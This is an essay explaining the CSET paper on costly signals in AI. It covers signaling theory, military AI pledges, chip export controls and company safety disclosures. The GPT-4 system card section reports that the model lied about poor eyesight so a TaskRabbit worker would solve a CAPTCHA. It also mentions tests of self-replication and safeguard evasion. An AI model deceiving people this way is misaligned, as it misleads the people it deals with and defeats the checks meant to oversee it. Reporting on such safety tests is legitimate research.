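# "Decoding Intentions": the CSET Paper on Costly Signals in AI

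## Costly signals and their four types

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published "Decoding Intentions: Artificial Intelligence and Costly Signals". The paper examines how governments and companies can make their intentions in artificial intelligence (AI) believable and judge the intentions of others. It proposes using costly signals, which CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* recommends for situations of low trust. The theory of costly signals comes from economics and the study of international crises.

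A promise is hard to believe when the speaker would profit from a false one. Suppose a company tells regulators that it will test a new AI system thoroughly before release. It would make this promise whether or not it meant to run the tests, because regulators who believe the promise will leave it alone. Economists and political scientists call such a statement cheap talk because it costs nothing to make or break. A costly signal is a statement or action that is believable because a sender who did not mean it would be less willing to bear its cost.

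### From job applicants to heads of state

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out the logic of costly signals for an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant is. In Spence's numerical example, one group of applicants produces 1 and another produces 2. Schooling adds nothing to anyone's output, but *y* units cost the more productive group *y*/2 in money and effort and the less productive group *y*. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive then stay out of school if 1 > 2 − *y\**, and the more productive attend if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when *y\** is between 1 and 2. If *y\** is 1.5, a less productive applicant who went to school would net 0.5 instead of 1, while a more productive one would net 1.25. Only the more productive applicants therefore go to school, which confirms the employer's belief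 that schooling indicates productivity.

Schooling sorts the two groups only if it costs one group more than the other. If it cost both the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Sorting also leaves both groups worse off. With the groups equal in size, an employer with no signal would pay everyone 1.5, which is more than either group nets once signaling starts.

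In 1976 Spence described a second device, the contingent contract, whose terms depend on what the buyer later learns about the goods. A warranty is such a contract, and it costs the maker of a sound product very little but the maker of a bad one a great deal.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied both devices to international relations. A leader who wants a rival to believe a threat can sink costs, by doing something expensive at the outset such as mobilizing troops, or can tie hands, by arranging to suffer later if the threat proves empty. Leaders in Fearon's model tie their hands through audience costs. An audience cost is the political or reputational penalty that voters, allies or (for a company) customers impose for a broken public promise. Leaders in the model do better on average by tying hands, but they also run a greater risk of war, since a leader who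 would be punished for backing down may end up preferring to fight. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits this analysis with separating commitment from signaling, which earlier writers had often confused. Tying hands changes what the sender will want to do later, while sinking costs can only show what kind of sender it already is.

### Quek's two-by-two

For two decades, almost all work on costly signals in international relations used Fearon's two types. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2021, Quek (2020) asked whether there were others. Fearon's types differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Each property has two possible values, so there are four combinations, and the literature had named only two.

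| | The cost is the same whatever the sender does | The cost depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid when the signal is sent** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| **Paid later** | Installment costs | Tying hands |

The sender incurs a sunk cost immediately and cannot recover it. An installment cost comes later, whether or not the sender keeps its word. Tying hands also creates a later cost, but only if the sender breaks its word. The sender incurs a reducible cost immediately but can offset it later by doing what it said. Tying hands and reducible costs are contingent costs, meaning that their final size depends on whether the sender keeps its word. "Decoding Intentions" uses all four types, although its short definition of a costly signal, a statement or action whose sender pays a price for backing down, strictly covers only the two contingent types.

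Quek's example for the lower left cell is an American nuclear base on an ally's soil. Building the base is a sunk cost, and running it is a large installment cost. Quek estimates that a single NATO base costs about $260 million a year to run, compared with $384 million in total for the special storage facilities inside existing European airbases. The base also carries the risk of an accident or a lost warhead, which may impress an adversary more than the money does.

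The example of reducible costs is a bomb shelter. A government that builds shelters for its civilians spends money now. It recovers part of the value in lives and property saved if it goes to war as it threatened, but the shelters are wasted if it was bluffing. Shelters make the threat to fight more believable because they reduce the government's losses in a war, even though they don't improve its chances of winning. Quek finds the same effect wherever a sender bears part of the cost in advance, as when someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel has already packed.

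Few real signals fit only one type. Fearon knew of hardly any pure cases of sinking costs, and Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, showed that mobilization, the standard example, also ties hands. A state must pay for mobilization whatever happens, which sinks costs, and mobilization raises the state's odds of victory, which ties its hands. If the public is watching, it also creates audience costs. Quek advises splitting a signal into its components and classifying each one.

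Unlike sunk costs, which have already been paid, installment costs are weakened as signals if the sender can stop paying them. Quek distinguishes installments the sender can't escape, for instance because tearing down a military base would cost more than keeping it, from those the sender could cancel. Observers have to give the second kind less weight, since the sender has only promised to keep paying. That promise may need support from tied hands, such as a penalty for stopping.

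### One promise, four ways to back it

In this invented example, a company promises to test a new AI model for six months before release. Keeping the promise is worth 0 to the company, and breaking it by releasing early is worth 5. Outsiders do not know this. For all they can tell, it may be a careful company with nothing to gain from an early release. The company could back its promise with a cost of 8 in any of the four ways.

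| How the company backs its promise | Result if it keeps its word | Result if it breaks its word | Its better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone (cheap talk) | 0 | 5 | Break |
| Sunk cost: it gives 8 to charity on the day of the promise | −8 | −3 | Break |
| Installment cost: it must give 8 to charity over the next two years | −8 | −3 | Break |
| Tying hands: it will lose 8 in business if it releases early | 0 | −3 | Keep |
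| Reducible cost: it deposits 8 and gets it back after six months of testing | 0 | −3 | Keep |

The two gifts to charity lower both results by the same amount, so early release stays 5 ahead and the company's later choice does not change. But the gifts can sort companies, as schooling sorts job applicants. Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to a careful company but only 6 to this one, because its customers will leave once it releases early. Only the careful company will give away 8 to be believed. If being believed were worth 9 to this company instead of 6, both would give, and outsiders would learn nothing from the gifts.

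Tying hands and the deposit make keeping the promise the better choice if the part of the cost that depends on that choice is larger than the gain from cheating. Here the gain is 5, so a penalty of 4 would still leave early release ahead by 1. A deposit of 8 also fails if only half is returned, because keeping the promise then yields −4 and breaking it −3. In the appendix to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, δ is the recoverable share, and the deposit binds this company only if δ × 8 is more than 5.

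The last two rows of the table have identical entries, but an outsider has to take different things on trust in each. In one, the company loses business only if customers notice the early release and mind it. In the other, the company has already paid the deposit, but somebody must still check that the tests took place.

### Quek's experiments

To test whether people read signals as the theory predicts, Quek ran four survey experiments on 5 and 6 December 2017, one for each type, with 1,707 American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All of them read that Country X and Country Z were disputing a piece of territory and that X had threatened war unless Z withdrew. Each then read about one type of cost, set at random to 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". In the reducible version, for example, X had already incurred the cost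 and would recover all of it by carrying out the threat. The respondents rated how likely X was to do so, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Type of cost | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 | Statistically significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 10 above 0 and above 2 (both p < 0.001) |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 10 above 0 (p = 0.035) and above 2 (p = 0.001) |
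| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | 10 above 2 only (p = 0.040) |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | All three steps (p < 0.001) |

A small cost did not raise credibility in three of the four experiments. Average credibility in those three was slightly lower at a cost of 2 than at 0, although chance could account for the differences. Quek connects this with Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender was unwilling to send a bigger one. The exception was reducible costs, which raised credibility at both levels. Quek guesses that respondents found it natural for X to go after money it could win back.

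Quek concludes that every type can raise credibility when the cost is high, but the evidence for installment costs is weak. The high-cost installment signal was significantly more credible than the low-cost one, but not than the no-cost one (p = 0.147). Quek interprets this as people discounting future costs.

Comparisons between the rows also need care, because wording alone changed the scores by more than a point. At a cost of zero, the four threats were materially the same, but their scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. A zero-cost threat worded as tying hands scored higher than the threat with the highest sunk cost. Part of the steep rise for reducible costs comes from their low starting point, and at a cost of 10 they scored about the same as tying hands (4.95 and 4.91). In the sunk-cost experiment, 54 percent of those who read a zero-cost threat still found it credible.

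The respondents were members of the public, recruited on a website, who judged two countries with no names, histories or armies. Quek kept the scenario simple to separate the four mechanisms, and cites a 2018 study in which a sample of elites reacted to costly signals much as a national sample did. In an earlier and less encouraging experiment by Quek, players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents were no more likely to back down when they did.

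The larger gap for AI is that Quek tested threats, while most signals about AI are reassurances: promises to test, disclose or hold back. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the four types to American promises about powerful AI. They had to reverse the reducible cost, so that the sender recovers its money by refraining instead of fighting. They cite Takei, who concluded from a 2025 survey experiment that audience costs can make assurances credible too. Still, everyone can see that a threatened war has not begun, whereas a company may be able to skip its promised tests in private.

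### Do audiences punish broken words?

Public promises are the most familiar way of tying hands, but they bind leaders only if an audience punishes those who break them. Historians and political scientists have disputed this idea since Fearon set it out in 1994. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Snyder and Borghard examined crises since 1945, including Suez, the Iran hostage crisis and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any sign of audience costs. Leaders kept their threats vague to keep their options open. Voters cared much more about the policy than about consistency, and they found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. The authoritarian governments being threatened did not reason as the theory predicts. The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying a dozen great-power crises.

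Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, answered that Trachtenberg's argument undermines itself. If leaders avoid clear public threats because such threats would bind them, the penalty they fear is real. One of Trachtenberg's own cases seems to show that penalty. In 1911 the German foreign secretary, Kiderlen, stirred up nationalist feeling over Morocco, and the government suffered badly at home when it settled for less. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, shared the doubts about the theory but thought case histories were a poor way to test it. A leader who foresees the penalty will not bluff, so audience costs may have most of their effect in crises where no penalty is ever seen, a difficulty Snyder and Borghard acknowledge. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) estimated the penalty statistically for each country and found that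 its size depended partly on press freedom and the rules for removing the executive. Those estimates rely on a formal model of how disputes unfold, and they don't show whether leaders in any particular crisis had the penalty in mind.

Quek responds to the doubters that they may have considered only one source of credibility. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade that he warned could last for months, which is an installment cost. He also moved the families of American personnel out of the base at Guantánamo, which is a reducible cost because it would have made a war less costly. Soviet military intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, and that report reached Khrushchev shortly before he wrote his letter of October 26 proposing a settlement. The timing suggests that the report influenced him, but nobody can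 say how much, because the same batch of intelligence included a heightened alert of American forces and a journalist's leak that an invasion was close.

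## The October 2023 paper and its government cases

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University in Washington, studies the talent, data and computing power behind AI, and its uses in cybersecurity and national security. The paper has three authors. Imbrie teaches at Georgetown's School of Foreign Service. Daniels was CSET's associate director of analysis. Toner was its director of strategy and sat on OpenAI's board. She has since become the head of CSET, as ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* reports.

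*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) warns that governments may misread one another. Private companies lead much of the work on AI, and a company's reasons for building something may differ from those of the country where it is based. A foreign government that sees a powerful new American model therefore has to guess the intentions of both the company and the US government. The paper argues that the risk of miscalculation and unintended escalation will grow as governments and companies compete to deploy more capable systems. Patell and Guest give an example from Xiao's 2025 study of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power, even though a private company had built the program.

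### Twelve kinds of signal

Imbrie and colleagues apply the four types of cost to three cases: military AI, "democratic AI" and companies' release of language models. This table summarizes their examples.

| | Military AI | Democratic AI | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Public policy statements, such as a pledge to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions | Commit in advance to specific responses if an adversary attacks a democracy with AI | Publish key facts about advanced models, including dangerous capabilities |
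| **Sunk costs** | Red teaming before deployment; emblems that show whose AI weapon it is | Due diligence guidance for firms in markets where misuse is likely | Trusted hosting services and test facilities |
| **Installment costs** | Continuing verification of AI systems; close accounting of computing power | Common certification standards and tools for AI auditors | Real-time monitoring of incidents and shared standards for data on them |
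| **Reducible costs** | Requirements and incentives for interpretable models and alternative designs | Prizes for research on AI safety and privacy | Publish impact assessments and internal audit results |

The paper's summary lists a few more examples, including public commitments to test models (tying hands), licensing and registration rules for algorithms (sunk costs), and accounting for the AI chips in data centers (installment costs).

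The paper's general definition covers only contingent costs, so it leaves out the table's two middle rows. A government that has paid for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, has spent the money even if it later uses the weapon recklessly. For those rows, an observer must instead ask whether a government that did not mean its promise would have paid anyway. This is harder to judge because the observer has to estimate what an insincere government stood to gain.

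Some of the examples would also fit better in another row of the table. An emblem on an AI weapon costs little to paint, but it lets everyone know whom to blame for an unlawful strike. A government that avoids unlawful strikes avoids that blame, so the emblem is an example of tying hands. A test facility is closer to Quek's bomb shelter than to a gift to charity, since it is useful to an owner who runs the tests and largely wasted on one who doesn't. This would make it a reducible cost, and a better signal than its place in the table implies.

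A government that requires companies to obtain licenses imposes most of the cost on them. A foreign observer can learn something about the government from the rule only if the government suffers too, for instance by losing the support of an industry it depends on. Due diligence guidance is an even weaker signal, because publishing advice costs a government almost nothing. Prize competitions, like guidance, may be good policy, but they aren't much of a costly signal either, because they are cheap compared with a defense budget.

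Interpretable models, whose inner workings people can inspect, are the paper's main example of a reducible cost. Whether they work as one depends on the conditions under which the developer recovers its money. Suppose the company from the earlier example spends 8 to make a model interpretable and later saves 6 because faults are easier to find. If it saves the 6 even after breaking its promise and releasing early, the saving gives it no reason to keep the promise. Only the part of the saving that depends on careful behavior can give it a reason.

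Verification and chip accounting produce evidence, so their value doesn't depend only on their cost. A low-cost inspection that would expose a broken promise can be worth more to a rival than a costly one that would not. Such an inspection also strengthens tied-hands commitments, since audiences can only punish broken promises they find out about.

### A pledge about military AI

The clearest American example of tying hands in this field is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which came out eight months before the paper. The State Department issued it on February 16, 2023, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law. The Declaration is not legally binding. States that endorse it agree that senior officials should oversee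 the most consequential military uses of AI, that systems should be tested throughout their working lives, and that operators should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The February text also called for human control over all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons.

If the United States breaks such a pledge, it faces a penalty only if others notice and object. In April 2023, the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2023) described the Declaration as a unilateral statement that the United States could turn into a multilateral commitment with its closest allies. It warned that the Declaration could "die on the vine" without significant American effort. By January 2024 the Declaration had 51 signatories, according to Semafor's *How autonomous weapons are changing the US military*, but China and Russia had not signed.

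Fifty-one governments have standing to complain about a breach, which puts some pressure on the United States to comply, but not much. An ally that depends on American protection may prefer to keep quiet. China and Russia would protest whatever the facts were, so other governments would learn little from their protests. American voters are no more reliable. Patell and Guest, writing about far more powerful AI than today's, doubt that voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the United States.

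Outsiders also cannot penalize a government for skipping a review if they cannot learn whether it took place. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires a senior-level review for certain autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of that review "in cases of urgent military need". When campaigners asked in January 2023 how the Pentagon had used the process, officials said they could not comment on specific weapons. The Pentagon had given a clearer answer in 2019.

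The State Department relaunched the Declaration with its first endorsing states in November 2023, and the new version left out the sentence on nuclear weapons, which had been the document's plainest promise. Much of the remaining text relies on words such as "appropriate", which leave a government room to argue that it has kept its commitments, much as leaders in the crises Snyder and Borghard studied kept their threats vague. Dropping the sentence did the United States no visible harm, but this is only weak evidence that the Declaration fails to tie governments' hands, because the United States kept the nuclear policy and repeated it elsewhere.

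Most notably, on November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) notes that France, Britain and the United States had already submitted a similar document in talks on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) treats the Biden-Xi agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus. As a signal, the agreement has one advantage over the Declaration because China is a party to it. If either side gave machines control of a launch and the other found out, the other would feel free to do the same. That prospect makes breaking the agreement costly. Congress has also put the principle into the defense authorization act for 2025. A president cannot withdraw a statute alone, but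 this one is a statement of policy and sets no penalty.

With other weapons, the emphasis in Washington has moved to speed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes a Secretary of War who calls for AI adoption at "wartime speed" and a Congress that is not keeping up. The group, which campaigns on AI policy, wants Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement in the use of lethal force. It sees fully autonomous weapons as an old concern and considers the spread of modern machine learning into many more kinds of operation more urgent. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so software that only sorts intelligence or suggests targets can fall outside it. A statute would tie hands more tightly than the Declaration does, because a president who ignored it would break the law as well as disappoint other governments. Someone outside the Pentagon would still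 need a way to check compliance.

### Democratic AI and unplanned costs

The paper's second case is democratic AI, which Imbrie and colleagues define as AI designed, developed and used with commitments to human rights, civil liberties, data protection and privacy. American officials who promote it signal to other democracies and China what kind of technology the United States stands for. Imbrie and colleagues consider this a powerful message about values but warn that it can have higher costs than the government planned.

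Talk of democratic AI can strain alliances. A partner that the United States needs for other reasons may use AI to watch its own citizens, and it will hear such talk as criticism. The talk also exposes American officials to charges of hypocrisy. The more often they condemn surveillance abroad, the more damage they suffer when someone points to surveillance at home.

The charge of hypocrisy works like an audience cost because a government that respects privacy can answer it more easily than one that doesn't. Speaking up therefore hurts an insincere government more. The quarrel with a partner doesn't distinguish sincere governments from insincere ones, because the partner takes offense whether or not Washington is sincere. And if the government didn't foresee the damage, speaking up doesn't show that it was willing to accept it. Observers learn about that willingness only if the government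 carries on after seeing the damage. What the paper calls an "inadvertently costly" signal may therefore harm the government without making it more credible.

### The chip export controls

Export controls on AI chips are a costlier signal than any declaration, and their history since 2022 shows what can happen to a signal that depends on the sender continuing to bear its costs. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to restrict China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips (*The United States Announces Export Controls*, 2023). The rule stopped designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls the policy a landmark in US-China relations. The administration then tightened the controls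 repeatedly, beginning with an update in October 2023 that closed loopholes in the first rule.

The main purpose of the chip controls was to deny China the chips, and they would have served it even if Beijing had drawn no conclusions about American intentions. But officials also promised that the controls would last. In a September 2022 speech quoted by Steinfeld (2025), the national security adviser Jake Sullivan argued that technology controls could become "a new strategic asset" if they were "robust, durable, and comprehensive". With the word "durable", Sullivan signaled to China that the restrictions would last, and to American allies that they would not be left enforcing them alone.

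Several kinds of cost backed that promise. The diplomacy needed to bring in allies with large chip industries, described in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), was a sunk cost. Lost sales were an installment cost, which American companies would bear for as long as the rule lasted, whatever China did. Another cost came later, when China retaliated by requiring licenses for exports of rare earths and critical minerals. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* concludes that this turned the controls into a contest in which both sides had leverage. A president who lifted the controls could also expect critics to call it weakness, which tied the president's hands to some degree.

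The controls also carried a reassurance to China, which was harder to sustain. The slogan "small yard, high fence", which appears in the title of the Asia Society's paper, promised strict limits on a few sensitive technologies and open trade in the rest. Every extension of the controls weakened that reassurance. The Asia Society finds that the yard has in effect widened to include AI, biotechnology and green technology as well as chips. A costly and clearly sincere signal can still leave the other side with a worse opinion of the sender's aims than the sender wanted.

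Reversals began in 2025, when President Trump's administration rescinded a framework from Biden's last days in office that would have capped exports of computing power to most countries. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful AI chip, in return for a quarter of the proceeds. By then Institut Montaigne had asked about the "conflicting signals" of American strategy in *Three Questions to Emily Benson* (2025).

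Quek's warning about installments that the sender can cancel applies here. In the earlier example, being believed was worth 10 to the careful company and 6 to the careless one, so a cost of 8 separated them. Suppose instead that a company pays the 8 in two yearly installments of 4 and can stop after the first. The careless company can make the promise, collect its 6, pay 4 and quit with a profit of 2. Both companies will then make the promise, so outsiders learn nothing from it. Export controls that a president can relax at will have this weakness from the start, and the reversals of 2025 made it obvious.

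The government's quarter share of the H200 proceeds goes further, because it pays the government for relaxing its own rule. Relaxing the rule also drew complaints at home. A writer at Common Dreams, a left-leaning opinion site, accused the administration of putting short-term corporate gains ahead of the public interest. The complaints did not stop the sales, so a foreign government that had expected American politics to keep the controls in place had reason to lower its estimate of that audience cost.

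None of this proves that the Biden administration was bluffing. It kept the controls and tightened them until it left office, and American firms have not recovered the sales they lost in those years. Patell and Guest call the underlying difficulty the "type shift" problem. Standard models of signaling assume that a state's aims stay fixed, but real governments change leaders and goals, so a signal that would be credible from an unchanging sender can fail. Beijing could learn from the 2022 controls how much Biden cared about chips, but not who would win the 2024 election. A reversal therefore does the most damage to promises meant to outlast the government that makes them, which is what "durable" meant.

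Reversibility is still useful for bargaining. Washington can't trade the controls for Chinese concessions unless Beijing believes they will end when it concedes, so they must be possible to lift. But controls that a president can easily lift don't prove lasting resolve. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that controls alone can even slow China much, partly because smuggling has undermined enforcement.

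Congress has meanwhile tried to make the policy firmer. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a set of export control bills. The Chip Security Act, also before Congress at the time, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorized places, a measure similar to the chip accounting in Imbrie and colleagues' list. By July Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, were criticizing a further round of American controls, arguing that such measures cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. China has thus seen the United States tighten, loosen and tighten its controls again in less than two years, and could reasonably take the latest rule as evidence of this year's policy only.

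### The recommendations

The paper's first piece of advice is to make costly signals part of a wider strategy. The chip controls show why, since sales that contradict a restriction cancel its message. But the advice is too general to follow, because an official could not tell from it which signals to drop or when a strategy was coherent enough.

Imbrie and colleagues give more specific advice about disclosure. They ask governments, which usually debate whether to conceal or reveal a capability, to consider how to reveal it and through which channel. Their model of a good channel is the direct line between Washington and Moscow, set up after the Cuban missile crisis. The October 2022 controls are a small example of a disclosure that began badly. Part of the policy came out on September 1, five weeks before the rest, and CSIS describes the confusion and criticism that followed. An official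 can act on this advice by deciding before any announcement who should hear it first and from whom.

Another recommendation is that government and industry coordinate their messages. When a company and its government make matching commitments, each commitment is easier to believe. The response to AlphaGo suggests that foreign militaries may treat the two as one sender anyway, so a government that ignores its companies' announcements leaves part of its signaling to them. Coordination is difficult because companies have their own interests and may see costs differently, as "Decoding Intentions" acknowledges. Putting the recommendation into practice would require a named office in regular contact with companies, which CSET's summary of the lessons does not propose.

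Imbrie and colleagues ask leaders to manage tradeoffs but give no rule for deciding which side should give way. Openness makes a promise easier to check, but it can expose private data or help an attacker. For example, verifying where chips are reassures a rival only if the rival can trust the results, and a detailed map of a country's computing power could also help an attacker choose targets.

Tabletop exercises, in which officials play through an invented crisis and discuss each move, are the recommendation a government could adopt most easily. "Decoding Intentions" proposes including costly signals in these games, with both allies and competitors, to bring out hidden assumptions and agree on ways to communicate in an emergency. The American team could write down what it meant by testing a new system in public or tightening an export rule, and the other team could write down what it understood.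 The difference between the two answers would directly measure the misreading the paper warns about. Allies would probably attend. Chinese officials might refuse or hide how they would really react, so exercises with a rival may have to begin with retired officials and academics, whose answers are franker but less certain to match their government's.

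## The company cases: GPT-4's system card and the delay of Claude

Imbrie and colleagues' third case covers two AI companies that tried to show they were careful. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a developer's account of a model's risks, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, delayed releasing its chatbot Claude. The paper concludes that the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible, while the system card was less successful as a signal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later objected to this part of the paper.

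### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* covers twelve kinds of risk, including false answers, weapons, privacy, cyberattacks and economic disruption. More than 50 outside experts helped test the model. OpenAI described how the model behaved both in an early version with few safeguards and in the version it released.

Some of the findings were embarrassing. One tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools and a supplier's catalog and used it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukemia drug. OpenAI noted that the same method could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. It could not, but in one exercise the model pretended to have poor eyesight to get a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep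 out bots.

OpenAI also admitted that ARC never had the final model and could not train the earlier versions for the task. It reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden requests, but that users could still get around the safeguards. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which contains the system card, OpenAI thanked the testers by name, which is evidence that testing took place, but added that taking part did not mean endorsing its release plans.

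The card took up OpenAI's time and caused it some embarrassment. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. It said the safety work took six months, although an earlier copy of the card gives eight. Only part of that time can be attributed to caution, because further training in the same months made GPT-4 more useful to customers, which a careless company would have wanted too. The embarrassing findings may have hurt OpenAI more in the long run. If GPT-4 later helped someone do harm, OpenAI could not claim that it hadn't known about the danger, and in that sense the card also tied OpenAI's hands.

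### How ChatGPT overshadowed the card

According to Imbrie and colleagues, researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks welcomed its system card. The card did less to convince a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety, because the company had released ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous "research preview". It ran on GPT-3.5, which many of OpenAI's customers were already using, and Imbrie and colleagues presume that this is why OpenAI did not publish such detailed safety tests for it.

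ChatGPT's popularity alarmed OpenAI's competitors. The paper reports that they tried to speed up or bypass their safety and ethics reviews, and that Google created a "green lane" for releasing products faster. OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid this kind of race to the bottom. Imbrie and colleagues add that critics attacked OpenAI over copyright, the working conditions of the people who labeled its data, and how easily people could trick its models into breaking their rules. They conclude that actions a company never meant as signals can overshadow the signals it sends on purpose.

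The green lane is good evidence that ChatGPT changed Google's behavior, but weaker evidence about OpenAI's intentions, because according to the paper, OpenAI did not expect so much attention. OpenAI's actions after seeing the reaction are more informative. Before launching GPT-4, it hired forecasters with strong track records to predict how the launch might speed up a race among AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce the effect. OpenAI published these predictions in the system card. It also wrote, presumably referring to ChatGPT, that recent launches had shown how little a quiet announcement can do when the public can easily try a new ability.

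OpenAI knew by March 2023 that a popular release could start a race and that a longer delay would probably help, but it released GPT-4 anyway. It did not explain in the system card why it chose not to wait. A company that cared about safety could have made the same choice, since OpenAI believed that it learned about risks by putting models into use. But the decision shows that there was a limit to how long OpenAI would delay a release for the sake of safety.

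### When Claude was ready

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 8, 2023) gives the company's earliest account of the delay. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* dates the decision to hold Claude back to about three months before ChatGPT came out, or around the end of August 2022. Claude 1 launched in March 2023, according to NDTV.

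Those dates fit the roughly six-month delay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later described at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said the company had been unsure whether Claude was safe and had not wanted to start a race. In February 2026 he called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), but he did not put a figure on the loss.

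OpenAI and Anthropic therefore delayed GPT-4 and Claude for about the same length of time, over nearly the same months. The contrast in the paper is that, while GPT-4 was still in testing, OpenAI released ChatGPT and Anthropic released nothing.

### Was the delay an installment cost?

Imbrie and colleagues classify Anthropic's lost revenue as an installment cost, and the loss did build up month by month. But a sender incurs an installment cost whether or not it keeps its word, and Anthropic lost revenue only while it held Claude back.

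Suppose a finished model would earn one unit of revenue a month. A company that holds it back for six months loses six units, and one that releases it immediately loses nothing. A true installment cost would take six units from both. Anthropic's lost revenue was therefore the price of holding Claude back, and every month it gave the company another reason to release it. Even if the loss counts as an installment cost, it is the cancelable kind that Quek tells observers to discount, because Anthropic could have ended it at any time by releasing Claude. By October 2023, when the paper came out, Claude had been on sale for seven months, so the lost revenue was a sunk cost for the paper's readers. They could infer something about Anthropic's character from it, but it didn't bind the company to anything.

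Some of the loss may also have been reducible. A reputation for caution can attract employees and business customers, and TIME subtitled its profile of Anthropic "the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy". "Decoding Intentions" says that winning back the money through a larger market share was not Anthropic's motive for the delay, though outsiders have little way to check this.

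A delay can still separate careful companies from careless ones. In the example, a company that doesn't mind starting a race releases its model at once, while one that would give up more than 1 a month to avoid a race waits. Outsiders can tell the two apart only if they know that the model was ready and that the company expected to make money from it. In 2022 the public knew neither. Anthropic had not announced that it was holding anything back, so most people received the signal only after Anthropic had given up the revenue from an earlier release.

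Anthropic may also have expected to lose much less by delaying Claude than it actually did. Amodei told Fortune that when Anthropic started, "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money", and OpenAI did not foresee ChatGPT's success. The delay shows only that Anthropic was willing to accept the loss it expected. A young company without a sales plan might also have waited because its product was unreliable or because it had too few computers to serve customers.

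Two things count against a purely commercial explanation for the delay. If Amodei feared that Claude would start a race, he must have expected people to notice it, and a product that people notice usually earns money. Anthropic also wrote that it began releasing Claude when its lead had shrunk, but a company thinking only of sales would have preferred to launch while it was ahead. However, both arguments rely on Anthropic's own account of its reasons.

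Anthropic kept the delay secret at the time. This made the delay a poor signal but somewhat better evidence of sincerity, because a company that wanted credit for restraint would have told people. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving up the chance to launch first, even if nobody can say how much it valued that chance.

It is less clear whether the delay slowed anyone. It could have postponed the race by about three months at most, because the release of ChatGPT then started one. Holding Claude back for another few months after that did little except leave the market to others. Amodei has said that the world probably "gained a few months", but in the TIME interview he called the decision "not totally clear-cut". By 2026 Anthropic was arguing, as quoted in Lawfare, that one company pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is". This fairly describes what happened in 2022, when OpenAI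 took the lead that Anthropic had passed up.

The delay also did not commit Anthropic to staying behind its rivals later. Some people in the AI safety community had understood that the company would not release models that pushed the frontier forward. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it told one person who asked that it had no such policy and that it believed the model was noticeably ahead of the competition. Others who had followed the company closely said they had never heard of the promise. Anthropic had not put the promise in writing, so nobody could show that the company had broken it.

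### Safety reports become a legal duty
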